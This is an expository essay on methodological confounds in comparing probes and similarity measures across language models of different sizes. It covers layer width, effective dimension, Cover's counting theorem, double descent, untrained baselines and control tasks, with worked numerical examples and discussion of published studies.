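# Confounds in comparing probes and similarity measures across models of different size

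## What changes in a network's activations when the network gets bigger?

Probes and similarity measures are tools for studying what a neural network represents about its inputs. A network passes an input, such as a sentence, through a series of layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. These numbers may encode features of the input, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or whether a request is harmful. A probe tests whether a simple classifier can predict one chosen feature from the activations. A similarity measure compares the activations of two networks as a whole.

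Researchers often use these tools to compare networks of different sizes, and they make two kinds of claim. One is that the larger model encodes some property better. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) trained probes to tell true statements from false ones in Qwen2.5, a family of open language models with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a network learns in training). Given a randomly chosen true statement and a randomly chosen false one, the probe on the smallest model ranked them in the wrong order 18% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the probe on the largest.

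The other claim is that larger models represent things more similarly to one another. In a well-known version of this claim, networks converge as they grow, even when one handles text and the other images. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) argue in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that much of this apparent convergence comes from the networks' width and depth.

Either claim could be true of the features. But a bigger network also has more activations per layer, more layers and often a different training history, and some of these differences affect both probes and similarity measures regardless of what the features are.

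### Tables, probes and scores

A representation is the table of activations that a layer produces for a set of inputs. It has n rows, one per input, and d columns, one per coordinate. The researcher chooses n; the architecture fixes d, the width of the layer. (A language model produces activations for every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, so the researcher also has to pick which token supplies the row. The last one is a common choice.)

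Here are two invented representations of the same four sentences, one from a layer of width 2 and one from a layer of width 3.

| Sentence | Small network (d = 2) | Large network (d = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 2, 1 | 1.2, 1.6, 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | 2, −1 | 1.2, 1.6, −1 |
| Rome is in Italy | −2, 1 | −1.2, −1.6, 1 |
| Rome is in Spain | −2, −1 | −1.2, −1.6, −1 |

A linear probe multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the total passes a threshold. Training the probe means finding good weights while the network stays frozen. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, use one of the simplest methods, which averages the rows of each class and takes the difference between the two averages as the weights. In the small table the true sentences average (0, 1) and the false ones (0, −1), so the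 probe uses the second coordinate and classifies all four sentences correctly. In the large table it uses the third coordinate and does equally well. A real test would score the probe on sentences not used in training.

A similarity score is computed without labels. It cannot match columns by position, because the tables have different numbers of columns and coordinate 1 of one network need not correspond to coordinate 1 of another. Many scores therefore compare relations between rows, such as distances. In both tables, the two Paris sentences are 2 apart, the two true sentences are 4 apart, and all other distances also agree. Under a score based on these distances, the two representations are identical, even though one has an extra column.

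### What moves with size

Width and depth (the number of layers, L) are the obvious changes, but they do not grow in proportion to each other, as the seven Qwen2.5 models show. Wu and Wei trained two probes, and the last column gives the number of weights in the larger one, which takes all layers as input at once.

| Model | Width d | Depth L | Weights in the all-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 896 | 24 | 21,504 |
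| 1.5B | 1,536 | 28 | 43,008 |
| 3B | 2,048 | 36 | 73,728 |
| 7B | 3,584 | 28 | 100,352 |
| 14B | 5,120 | 48 | 245,760 |
| 32B | 5,120 | 64 | 327,680 |
| 72B | 8,192 | 80 | 655,360 |

From the smallest model in the family to the largest, parameter count grows about 147-fold, width 9-fold and depth a little over 3-fold, and the all-layer probe has 30 times as many weights. A trend in probe error plotted against parameter count could therefore reflect any of these quantities. Wu and Wei checked this by predicting the error of left-out models from one quantity at a time. Over their six tasks, width predicted the all-layer probe's error about as well as parameter count did. Predictions from width were typically off by 0.219 in log error, and those from parameter count by 0.216. On the true-or-false task alone, width did better (0.156 against 0.187). Depth did worse in both comparisons.

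In three pairs of models with equal depth but different size, the larger model's error was still about 30% lower on average, as the paper's size law predicts. That makes depth an unlikely explanation for the trend. Width could still explain it, because in the Qwen2.5 pair (1.5B and 7B) the larger model is more than twice as wide. The 7B and 32B models have more error than the fitted line predicts, and they are also the two with unusual shapes. The 7B model has fewer layers than the 3B, and the 32B is no wider than the 14B. Two models are not much evidence, but one would expect this pattern if shape mattered as well as size.

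Width counts columns. It leaves open how many directions the rows actually spread out in, and for that researchers look at the covariance matrix of the table. Rotate the axes until the new coordinates no longer correlate with each other; the variances along the new axes are the eigenvalues, λ₁, λ₂ and so on. The participation ratio turns them into a single number:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

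Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, describe the participation ratio (PR) as a soft count of the nonzero eigenvalues. For the eigenvalues 5, 5, 5, 5, the sum is 20 and the squares add up to 100, so PR is 20²/100 = 4. For 17, 1, 1, 1, the sum is still 20 but the squares add up to 292, so PR is 400/292, or about 1.4, because nearly all the variance lies along one direction. Both invented tables above have eigenvalues of 4 and 1 (the large one has an additional 0), so both have a PR of 25/17, about 1.5. A layer of 4,096 coordinates whose variance is shared equally among 30 directions, with none in the rest, has a PR of exactly 30. From here on, "effective dimension" means the participation ratio.

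Real layers are not far from that. Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, measured ten instruction-tuned models between 2,880 and 8,192 coordinates wide. Guda first removed the direction of the predicted token and the few directions of greatest variance, then computed the participation ratio of everything left. It came out between 33 and 65. Llama 8B and Mistral 7B, both 4,096 wide, had 40 and 44; Llama 70B, twice as wide, had 36; and the two narrowest models had 48 and 65. Effective dimension did not grow with width at all. (With the strongest directions left in, the figures would probably be lower still.)

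Lee, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Signatures of Compositionality Across a Language Model's Lifetime*, seem to find the opposite. The number of directions needed to cover 99% of the variance grew in proportion to width, with a correlation above 0.99. They also computed the participation ratio but chose not to interpret it, partly because it covered only 60–80% of the variance.

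A made-up pair of layers shows that the two results are compatible. Each layer has 30 strong directions with variance 1, and another 3 units of variance spread evenly over weak directions, 1,000 in the narrow layer and 4,000 in the wide one. The participation ratio is about 36 in both, but covering 99% of the variance takes 920 directions in the narrow layer and 3,590 in the wide one. Widening the layer has added only weak directions. These barely affect a measure that weights directions by variance, but a probe can put a large weight on any of them.

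Estimates of the number of degrees of freedom along a curved surface through the data change little with width. Lee and colleagues put this number at around 10 regardless of width, and *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) reports peaks of 19 to 22 for widths from 768 to 2,048.

All these numbers also depend on the inputs. Chun and colleagues show that, under fairly mild conditions, the measured 1/PR is roughly 1/n + 1/d plus the 1/PR that unlimited data would give, where n is the number of inputs and d is the width. The 1/d term applies when the coordinates are a sample from a larger population, like the neurons in a brain recording. When the researcher observes the whole layer, the bias comes from the number of inputs. With 224 inputs, the number Guda used, a true PR of 50 would be measured as about 41. Those 224 prompts were 14 questions in 16 wordings each, so they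 were less varied than 224 separate questions would be.

Extreme activations can sharply lower the participation ratio. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, describe massive activations as a few coordinates with exceptionally large values, and study them in six models from four families. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) had already documented them in models with up to 70 billion parameters. Adding a single direction of variance 3,000 to the 30 directions of variance 1 reduces the participation ratio from 30 to 1.02. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026) points out that one outlier can also bring a related ratio, computed from the raw squared activations of each coordinate, down to 1 at any width.

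Extreme activations don't seem to grow steadily with model size. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in the larger Llama-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B. Where middle layers had such extremes, one or two directions accounted for 50–90% of the variance. The 2024 study, however, lists Llama-3-8B among the models with massive activations. The two studies may differ because they read different tokens, since these values occur on particular tokens. Either way, a difference between a small and a large model may come from a dominant outlier that only one of them has, rather than from size.

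That leaves the training data and the recipe, meaning everything else about how the developers trained the model. According to Wu and Wei, each doubling of size multiplies the all-layer probe's error on true and false statements by 0.76 in the Qwen3.5 family and by 0.93 in Ministral-3. Their fitted curves also show that, at 8 billion parameters, the probe needs about 140 labelled examples to get halfway from chance to its best error in Qwen3.5 and about 1,200 in Qwen2.5, a difference that size cannot explain.

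Studies that pool model families have trouble separating the effect of size from other differences between the families. Li and Kim tested grammaticality probes on 25 models, and the share of 67 test sets on which the probe succeeded ranged from 13.4% in Pythia-14M to 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. In a second experiment, parameter count explained between 51.5% and 59.0% of the variation among models. But every model they tested below 100 million parameters is a Pythia and the largest is a Qwen3, so some of the variation attributed to size may come from differences in recipe. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that average probe accuracy rose from 0.63 at 0.6 billion parameters to nearly 1.00 at 30 billion, but was only 0.74 for a model of comparable size with another architecture.

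Comparing models within one family helps control for training data. The Pythia models all train on the same public collection of text, whereas the makers of Llama and Mistral have not released their data. Width and depth still vary across the Pythia models, however, and probe accuracy may not rise smoothly with size. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), probes on Pythia stay near chance at 160 and 410 million parameters but reach accuracies of 0.65 to 0.71 at the sizes from 1 billion up.

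### Two ways to go wrong

A confound changes along with the thing under study and affects the measurement by itself, so whether width is a confound depends on the claim. Wu and Wei want to help safety teams predict how well a monitor will work on a new model, and for that purpose it doesn't matter whether a low error comes from better features or from more coordinates. But someone who concludes that the large model has a feature the small one lacks needs to know which of the two caused the low error.

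One kind of error that confounds can cause is a measured difference where the features are the same. For example, Gröger and colleagues report that some similarity scores rise with width even for unrelated representations, so two wide networks can look more alike than two narrow ones by chance alone.

The measurement may also hide a real difference between models. Wu and Wei looked at 14 public safety datasets. A classifier that sees only which words occur, without a network, separates the labels to some degree on all of them and perfectly on some. With 32 labelled examples, Wu and Wei's all-layer probe on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 ranked at least 90% of pairs correctly on half of these datasets. On data that easy, a much weaker model could score nearly as well, and a large difference in what the two models represent would produce little or no difference in accuracy. Wu and Wei built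 harder datasets for this reason. Corrections tend to target the opposite error, where the measurement shows a difference that isn't real, and a correction that is too strong can hide a real difference.

### Decodable, present, used

Saying that a network "encodes" a property can mean three things. The property may be present in the activations, which means that some function of them, however complicated, recovers it. It may be decodable by a linear probe, which means that a weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. Or the network may use the property, which means that the network's output depends on it.

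The small table above shows that a property, such as "a truth about Paris or a falsehood about Rome", can be present without being linearly decodable. The sign of the product of a row's two coordinates shows whether the sentence has this property, but no choice of weights and threshold on the two coordinates classifies all four sentences correctly. Adding a third coordinate that holds the product lets a linear probe succeed, even though the row contains no new information about the sentence. A larger network could differ from a smaller one in this way. The difference would be real, but it would be in how easy the property is to read, so it would be wrong to say that the small model doesn't represent it.

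The example shows why low probe accuracy does not imply that a property is absent. Researchers have often assumed that it does, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method. High accuracy does not show that training put the property there, either. In studies that Belinkov reviews, probes trained on networks with random weights could still decode a good deal of information.

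A probe's success also doesn't show that the network uses the property being predicted. Researchers train the probe after the network is finished, without using the network's output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks on data where a property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for the task. Probes could still learn to predict that property.

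To test whether a network uses a direction in its activations, a researcher has to change the activations and see how the network's behavior changes. Guda did this for directions grouped by variance. Disturbing the high-variance group changed the generated text immediately, and disturbing the next group changed it several tokens later. The many remaining directions each have little variance, so a measure weighted by variance would mostly miss them, but the models needed them at every step of generation.

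## Does a wider layer make a probe look better by itself?

A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of the layer, so a probe on 8,192 coordinates has more than ten times as many weights as a probe on 768. The extra weights let it fit more labellings of the training inputs, including meaningless ones, but this does not guarantee higher accuracy on new inputs.

### How many labellings a linear probe can fit

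Suppose each of n inputs gets one of two labels. There are 2ⁿ ways to do this. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many of them a linear classifier with d weights can reproduce without a mistake, and researchers usually cite the 1965 paper that followed:

C(n, d) = 2 × [(n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose d−1)]

The formula holds when any d rows are linearly independent and the boundary between the classes passes through the origin. A probe with an adjustable threshold has one more weight, so d + 1 replaces d. Cover and Efron trace the result for two and three dimensions back to Steiner in 1826.

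The proof adds one input at a time. Every labelling that was separable before remains separable with at least one label for the new input. Both labels work only if some separating boundary can pass exactly through the new input, because tilting that boundary slightly can put the input on either side without changing the other labels. Requiring the boundary to pass through a point removes one dimension, so both labels work for C(n, d−1) of the labellings. That gives C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and applying this rule repeatedly produces the sum.

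We can check this on the four sentences in the previous section's two-coordinate table. With a threshold, the probe has three weights and can fit C(4, 3) = 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. It cannot fit "a truth about Paris or a falsehood about Rome" or the reverse. With a fourth weight, it can fit all 16.

Dividing C(n, d) by 2ⁿ gives the share of all labellings that the probe can fit. This share equals the chance of getting fewer than d heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin, so it is exactly one half when n = 2d. Cover proposed 2d inputs, or two per weight, as the natural capacity of a linear classifier. The share changes quickly around that point. For 2,000 inputs, it rises from about 1% at 950 weights to about 99% at 1,050.

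With 768 weights and 2,000 inputs, a probe can fit roughly 1 in 10²⁵ of the possible labellings, according to the approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*. With 8,192 weights, it can fit all of them, since it has more weights than inputs. The amount of variance along each direction makes no difference. As long as the rows stay linearly independent, a layer with 4,096 coordinates and an effective dimension of 40 allows as many labellings as a layer of the same width with equal variance in every direction, because the probe can put a huge weight on a direction with little variance.

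### Why a perfect fit need not help on new inputs

Now let a coin decide every label. The probe on 8,192 coordinates still reaches 100% accuracy on its 2,000 training inputs. On new inputs it averages 50%, and so does the probe on 768, because nothing in the activations predicts the coin. Cover's count therefore inflates training accuracy and leaves held-out accuracy alone, provided that the test labels are independent of the training labels. (Control tasks break this condition on purpose, by giving a word the same random label wherever it appears.)

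Cover also calculated how often a new input is ambiguous, meaning that some of the boundaries that fit the training data perfectly put it in one class and others put it in the other. For random labels, the ambiguous share of new inputs is C(n, d)/C(n, d+1), where d now counts the coordinates but not the threshold. In large layers, this share is close to 1 until n reaches 2d and close to d/(n − d) beyond that. With 2,000 training inputs, about 62% of new inputs are ambiguous at width 768 and all of them are at width 8,192. Reducing the share to 5% takes about 21 training inputs per coordinate, or about 16,000 for the narrow layer and 172,000 for the wide one.

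Real probes need far less. They benefit from two things that Cover deliberately left out: real classes form clusters, and training methods tend to place the boundary midway between the classes.

### The best number of dimensions

With real labels, a wider layer can raise or lower held-out accuracy. *Optimal Representation Size* (Njaradi, Dominé and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect exactly for a simplified version of pretraining and probing. The first stage finds the principal components of unlabelled inputs, which are the directions of greatest variance, and keeps the top m. The second stage uses least-squares regression to fit a linear probe for numerical targets to n labelled inputs, described only by those m directions. The inputs have equal variance in every direction except one, where it is larger.

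The resulting error has three parts. Some of the true pattern is missing, because it lies in directions that the first stage dropped or that n inputs are too few to pin down. Some of the dropped pattern leaks back in as a false signal, because the strong direction correlates with both what the first stage kept and what it dropped. The third part is noise, and its size depends on the ratio γ = m/n. Noise in the labels enters the test error multiplied by

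min(γ, 1) / |γ − 1|

The multiplier is small for small γ, goes to infinity at γ = 1 and shrinks again beyond it, a pattern known as double descent. When m is just below n, the regression can only just fit every noisy label, and doing so takes very large weights. When there are many more directions than labels, infinitely many sets of weights fit the labels perfectly, and the standard method picks the set with the smallest weights.

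The next table applies this to 2,000 labelled inputs and the widths of the Qwen2.5 models from the previous section. It assumes that the probe uses the whole layer and is trained with no penalty on large weights, and that the layer's coordinates are uncorrelated with equal variance.

| Width | Random labellings a linear classifier can fit | True pattern recovered | Noise multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
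| 896 | about 2 in a million | 100% | 0.81 |
| 1,536 | practically all | 100% | 3.3 |
| 2,048 | all | 98% | 42 |
| 3,584 | all | 56% | 1.3 |
| 5,120 | all | 39% | 0.64 |
| 8,192 | all | 24% | 0.32 |

The features are equally good in every row of the table, yet a plot of test error against model size would show a large hump at the 3B model, whose width is close to the number of labels. With 4,000 labels, the hump would be nearer the 7B model. If the labels contain as much noise as signal, only the narrowest probe in the table does better than always guessing the average. So giving a probe more weights doesn't guarantee a better score. If error falls from the 3B model to the 72B, the hump alone could explain it, even if the larger model's features are no better.

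Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights, called regularisation, which flattens the hump and weakens the link between a layer's width and the probe's freedom to fit. In ridge regression, the standard penalised form of least squares, a direction with variance λ counts as λ/(λ + μ) of a free weight, where μ is the strength of the penalty. The two invented layers of the previous section each have 30 strong directions, plus 1,000 or 4,000 weak ones. Without a penalty, the probe has 1,030 or 4,030 free weights, up to the number of training inputs. With μ = 0.1 it has the equivalent of 56 or 57. With μ = 0.001 it has 780 or 1,744, so a light penalty still leaves the wider layer with an advantage in fitting.

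The same μ can also have different effects in different models. If one layer has activations ten times as large as another's, its variances are a hundred times as large, and a penalty of 0.1 acts on it like a penalty of 0.001. Multiplying the narrow layer's activations in the example by ten would raise its number of effective weights from 56 to 780 without changing its features. The results of a study that fixes one penalty for all models can therefore reflect differences in activation scale, which is a good reason to choose μ separately for each model on validation data.

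Keeping fewer principal components is another way to constrain the probe. Njaradi and colleagues find three regimes for how many to keep. When both unlabelled and labelled inputs are scarce, the first stage cannot find the useful directions, so it is best to keep every component. When unlabelled inputs are plentiful but labels are few, it is better to keep only a few components. When labels are plentiful too, the regression can learn which directions matter, so dropping any of them gains little. Compression helps over a wider range when the labels are noisier or the task is more closely aligned with the strong direction.

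Njaradi and colleagues tested this on Pythia models, using training steps as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data and movie-review sentiment as the main task. At 2,000 labels, the models that had trained for longer gained more from compression. With larger labelled sets, accuracy kept rising with m. At around 100 labels, the best m was high again, although the second regime suggests a small one. They attribute this to a weak match between sentiment and the leading components. If they are right, a researcher cannot decide how many dimensions to keep from the number of labels alone.

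In every case, tuning m did at least as well as using the full layer. In nine further tests on language tasks from the GLUE benchmark, the best m did not depend systematically on whether the model had 70 or 410 million parameters. This result does not support the idea that a larger model needs a larger probe, though it covers only a doubling of width, from 512 to 1,024 coordinates. A comparison at full width sets m to each model's layer width, which may be near the best value for one model and far from it for another.

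### Untrained baselines

Theory of this kind assumes a fixed amount of information. But a real layer may use its extra coordinates to hold new combinations of the input, in which case a wider layer can help a probe even if the network has learned nothing from training. The direct way to measure this is to probe a network with random weights. Two careful studies from just before transformers became dominant did this, and their estimates of the effect sizes are still useful.

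In *No Training Required*, Wieting and Kiela (2019) tested how much of a sentence encoder's score comes from training the encoder. As a baseline, they averaged the 300-number vectors of the words in each sentence. They also passed the same word vectors through untrained encoders with random weights and 4,096 outputs. They then trained a logistic regression (a standard linear probe) on each of these sentence representations for ten tasks, such as sentiment, question type and paraphrase. For comparison, they trained InferSent, an existing encoder design that also has 4,096 outputs, on labelled sentence pairs.

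Averaged over the ten tasks, the 300-number baseline scores 79.9, the simplest random encoder 81.8 and InferSent 84.5. (Two of the ten scores are correlations times 100, and the others are accuracies.) Taking the best random encoder on each task gives 82.9. Someone who compared InferSent with the 300-number baseline would credit training with 4.7 points, but 3.0 of those come without training the encoder. Wieting and Kiela note that older papers made this kind of comparison, and they recommend a random baseline of the same dimension as the model under test.

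They also varied the width of the random encoders from 512 to 24,576. Scores mostly rose with width, though on some tasks the simplest encoder seemed to start overfitting. They explain the trend by Cover's observation that a problem becomes easier to separate when it is mapped nonlinearly into a higher dimension. But if an encoder only multiplies the word vectors by a random matrix and averages the results, each of its 4,096 outputs is a weighted sum of the 300 numbers in the average word vector. A linear probe on those outputs can draw only the boundaries it could already draw on that average. The probe can separate more only if the encoder includes a nonlinear step, such as taking the largest value over the words instead of the average.

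A nonlinear step still cannot restore information that the encoder has discarded. The probe on the simplest random encoder identified which of 1,000 words a sentence contains 97.1% of the time, up from 87.5% with the 300-number baseline. But its accuracy in detecting whether two neighbouring words had been swapped was 49.8%, compared with 50.0% for the baseline. Pooling over the words discards their order, and going from 300 coordinates to 4,096 does not restore it. Random recurrent encoders, which read the words in sequence, reached 55.2% and 62.9% on the swap task.

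Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, kept the layer width fixed and varied the amount of training data for the probe. They studied recurrent networks (LSTMs) with 1,000 coordinates per layer. Their probe had one hidden layer, which made it more flexible than a linear probe. It predicted either a word's part of speech (45 tags) or its supertag, a finer description of the word's role in the sentence (1,327 tags). The full dataset has about 50,000 sentences, and they repeated the experiment with 10% and 1% of the training sentences. The "word only" columns show the accuracy of giving each word its most frequent tag in the training set.

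| Probe data | Part of speech: untrained | Trained | Word only | Supertag: untrained | Trained | Word only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 93.8 | 96.9 | 89.9 | 85.4 | 93.1 | 71.6 |
| 10% | 90.6 | 96.1 | 88.6 | 77.0 | 90.1 | 68.3 |
| 1% | 74.5 | 94.8 | 81.8 | 62.0 | 83.9 | 62.3 |

When the probe is trained on all the training data, the untrained network is within 3.1 points of the trained language model on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, it falls 20.3 points behind and does worse than the word-only rule. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising the tags that go with combinations of neighbouring words, which only works once it has seen enough combinations. To check, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and the untrained networks beat every trained one. A random network preserves word identity fairly well, while training replaces some of that detail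 with features that carry over to new sentences.

The amount of labelled data can hide a difference between two networks. Given enough labels, a probe on a small trained model may also reach an accuracy similar to that of a probe on a large one by memorising word combinations. Comparing the two at several amounts of data would reveal this. Later researchers designed the control task to test for such memorisation. Others repeated the untrained baseline on transformers, where it helped settle an argument about width.

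### The XOR debate

The argument took place on the forum LessWrong, in the post *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* and its comments. The exclusive or (XOR) of two features is true when exactly one of them is true. The post describes an experiment on true and false statements about city locations. Half of the statements contained "not", and each was prefixed with either "Alice:" or "Bob:". Linear probes on LLaMA-2-13B could decode the XOR of "starts with Alice" and "contains not" almost perfectly on held-out statements, even though the model has no obvious use for such a feature.

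The author trained each probe on 80% of the 3,000 statements. With 2,400 training statements in 5,120 coordinates, the probe could have fitted any labelling, so its training accuracy provides no information. The held-out accuracy provides some, but a layer this wide might still contain XORs by accident, as a random nonlinear encoder might.

The author tested this by shuffling the values within each of the model's weight matrices and rerunning everything. The shuffled network has the same width, inputs and overall distribution of weights, but it loses the structure the model learned. Probes could still tell Alice from Bob and detect the word "not". On the XOR they did no better than 75%, which a probe can reach by answering yes whenever at least one of the two features is present. That answer is right for three of the four combinations and wrong when both features are present. The 5,120 coordinates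 alone therefore do not explain the trained model's near-perfect score. One commenter's toy experiment suggests a limit to this conclusion. In that experiment, random, untrained layers did make XORs decodable if the input contained many copies of each feature, and a shuffled network may have fewer such copies than a trained one.

The rerun also produced some accuracies well below 50%, and commenters objected that a probe with nothing to learn should score about 50%. The cause was how the author had split the data. Suppose the dataset has ten statements about India, five true and five false. If five true and three false ones land in the training set, the probe learns that "India" goes with "true". The two left for the test set are both false, and the probe gets both wrong. Splitting a balanced dataset makes any accidental pattern in the training set appear in reverse in the test set.

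Pairing statements with their negations may have made this worse. If "Calgary is in Canada" is in the test set and "Calgary is not in Canada" is in the training set, a probe that memorises the place names and ignores "not" will give the wrong answer. A wide layer makes such memorising easy, so width could lower accuracy here. One commenter proposed drawing the training and test sets independently, with replacement, though the two sets would then overlap somewhat. The author instead repeated the experiment with 10,000 less tightly balanced inputs, and the scores far below 50% disappeared.

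The debate offers only weak evidence about the effect of model size. Another commenter found that XOR probes on Pythia-70M beat 75% only at the last layer and at one point in training. In a different attempt, which used 100,000 product reviews and an unnamed internal model, probes reached over 90% on the two separate features and at most 75% on their XOR. These probes used other features and other data, so the results cannot show that XORs become decodable as models grow. The probes at 5,120 coordinates do have a control, the shuffled network, but a comparison between sizes would need one for each model.

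### The grammaticality study

Li and Kim's study of grammaticality is a good test case because its size effect is so large, with a success rate of 13.4% in Pythia-14M and 94.0% in Qwen3-14B. Each probe was trained on 1,600 sentences. Layers have 128 coordinates in Pythia-14M and 5,120 in Qwen3-14B, so there were 12.5 training sentences per coordinate in the small model and 0.3 in the large one. By Cover's counting theorem, an unconstrained linear probe could fit almost no random labelling of those sentences in Pythia-14M, but could fit every labelling in Qwen3-14B.

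But the weights of Li and Kim's probe are not freely fitted. They are the difference between the two class averages, so the probe cannot search for a direction that happens to fit. With random labels, each training sentence pulls this difference slightly towards itself, and the other sentences add noise. Comparing the size of the pull with the noise shows that the probe gets a fraction of about Φ(√(PR/n)) of its own training labels right, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, PR is the effective dimension and n is the number of training sentences. With an effective dimension of 50 and 1,600 sentences, this comes to 57%. A probe with 5,120 freely fitted weights would get 100%. The effective dimension therefore sets the expressivity of this kind of probe, and the measurements in the previous section showed no sign that the effective dimension grows with width.

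The scoring also guards against false successes. In the experiment behind the two percentages, Li and Kim trained the probe on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook and tested it on a separate benchmark, so memorising the training sentences would not help. The probe counted as successful only if it beat probes trained on shuffled labels by a statistically significant margin of at least 5 percentage points.

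They also ran a control that tests the effect of width. In many of the benchmark's sentence pairs, the error becomes apparent at a known word. Both versions are still grammatical at the word just before it, so a probe there should detect no difference. Across the models, including the widest, the average accuracy of those probes was between 2.62 points below and 1.65 points above that of the shuffled-label probes. Extra coordinates therefore do not make this probe detect a difference where none exists.

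Extra coordinates might still make a real difference easier to detect. Suppose that the grammatical and ungrammatical averages lie 0.1 standard deviations apart in every coordinate, and that the coordinates are independent. With 1,600 training sentences, the probe then scores about 69% on 128 coordinates and 99.9% on 5,120, even though each coordinate is equally informative in both layers. If instead the total distance between the averages is the same as it was at 128 coordinates, the other 4,992 add only noise and accuracy drops to about 57%. Real coordinates are far from independent, so both examples exaggerate the effect of width. Width could have contributed a good deal to the trend Li and Kim found, or could have worked against it, and their design can't distinguish these cases. Reducing every model to the same number of dimensions would help, but it has drawbacks.

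They report no untrained baseline either. I would not expect a random network to do well on the test across benchmarks, which requires recognising errors in sentences of a new kind. It might do better in their second experiment, where some probes were trained and tested on sentences from the same set, and recurring words could reveal the label as they did for Zhang and Bowman.

Counting each test set as either a success or a failure also makes the trend look steeper than it is. A test set counts as a failure if the probe beats the shuffled labels by 4 points, but can count as a success if the margin is 6 points. In five of the strongest models, the successful English probes had an average accuracy of only 66.6%, so a modest rise in accuracy can turn dozens of failures into successes. Pythia-14M is also an outlier, since every other model succeeded on at least 27 of the 67 test sets (40%).

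Finally, there is direct evidence that the probe underestimates the small models. All 25 models assign the higher probability to the grammatical sentence of a pair more often than chance. Li and Kim compared this with how often the probe ranks the same pairs correctly. In small models the probe did worse than the model's own probabilities, by up to 13.4 points, while in large models it did better, by up to 6.9 points. The correlation between this difference and the logarithm of the parameter count was 0.79. The small models' outputs thus reflect distinctions that the probe fails to pick up in their final layer. Part of the rise from 13.4% to 94.0% is therefore an improvement in how well this probe can read the layer, rather than growth in what the models know about grammar.

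## Do control tasks or description length correct for a more expressive probe?

Random labels keep a probe's held-out accuracy at chance only if the test set shares no items with the training set, and in many probing datasets the two overlap. In part-of-speech probing, for example, the word "the" appears thousands of times in training and again in testing, so a probe can score well by recognising the word and recalling its tag. A probe with more weights can memorise more words this way. Researchers have proposed several corrections, which either subtract a score for memorising or measure how much effort the probe needs to reach its accuracy. Most of the evidence for them comes from comparing probes on a single model, where the layer width is fixed.

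### How a control task works

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured memorisation directly. For part-of-speech tagging, they randomly assigned each distinct word in the dataset one of the 45 tags, with common tags more likely. If "cat" was assigned the verb tag, they labelled it a verb in every sentence. They then trained the same kind of probe on the same activations with the new labels. Neither grammar nor context helps to predict these labels, so the probe has to identify each word from its activations and memorise which tag goes with it.

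Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. Even a probe that memorises the training data perfectly cannot quite reach 100% on the control task, because it has to guess the tags of words that appear only in the test set.

The table shows their results for the first layer of ELMo, a recurrent language model with 1,024 coordinates per layer. The weight counts are calculated from each probe's design and exclude constant terms.

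| Probe | Weights | Part of speech | Control | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 46,080 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 1,069,000 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 10,690 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 10,690 | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

A rank-10 probe first reduces the layer to 10 weighted sums, then computes all 45 tag scores from those. The four probes differ by at most 0.3 points on the real task but by up to nearly 29 points on the control task. The two smallest have the same number of weights, but the one with a nonlinear hidden layer memorises far more, so the number of weights is a poor guide to expressivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most common way to limit a probe, did not reliably help.

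All four probes read the same activations, so any differences in their control accuracy must come from the probes, and the control task therefore works for choosing a probe. *Model Internal Sleuthing* applies the task to newer language models and also finds that linear probes are generally more selective than probes with a hidden layer.

Hewitt and Liang then used selectivity to compare representations. The linear probe is slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, 97.2% against 96.6%. But selectivity is higher on the second layer, 31.4 against 26.0, because control accuracy there is only 65.2%. They suggest that words are easier to identify from the first layer because it is closer to the input, and that the probe uses a word's identity to predict its part of speech. An untrained network on top of ELMo's word embeddings reaches 96.3% accuracy, but its selectivity is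 only 20.6. Judged by accuracy alone, the second layer would seem to have learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

### Control accuracy depends on the representation

The two ELMo layers have the same width and were tested with the same kind of probe, so the 6-point difference in control accuracy must come from the activations. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) ran the control task on GPT-2 and on a copy with all its weights randomly reset. Resetting the weights lowered control accuracy from 48.8% to 35.8% for a linear probe and from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with hidden layers, so control accuracy does not depend only on the probe.

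A third method trains a short sequence of vectors to place before the input, so that GPT-2 itself outputs the tag. It had the lowest selectivity of the three, with a control accuracy of 74.5%. But on the reset network it reached only 13.1% on the real task, barely more than always guessing the most common tag, while the other two reached 38.8% and 47.9%. So of the three methods, it learns the most by itself if judged by the control task, but the least if judged by the untrained baseline.

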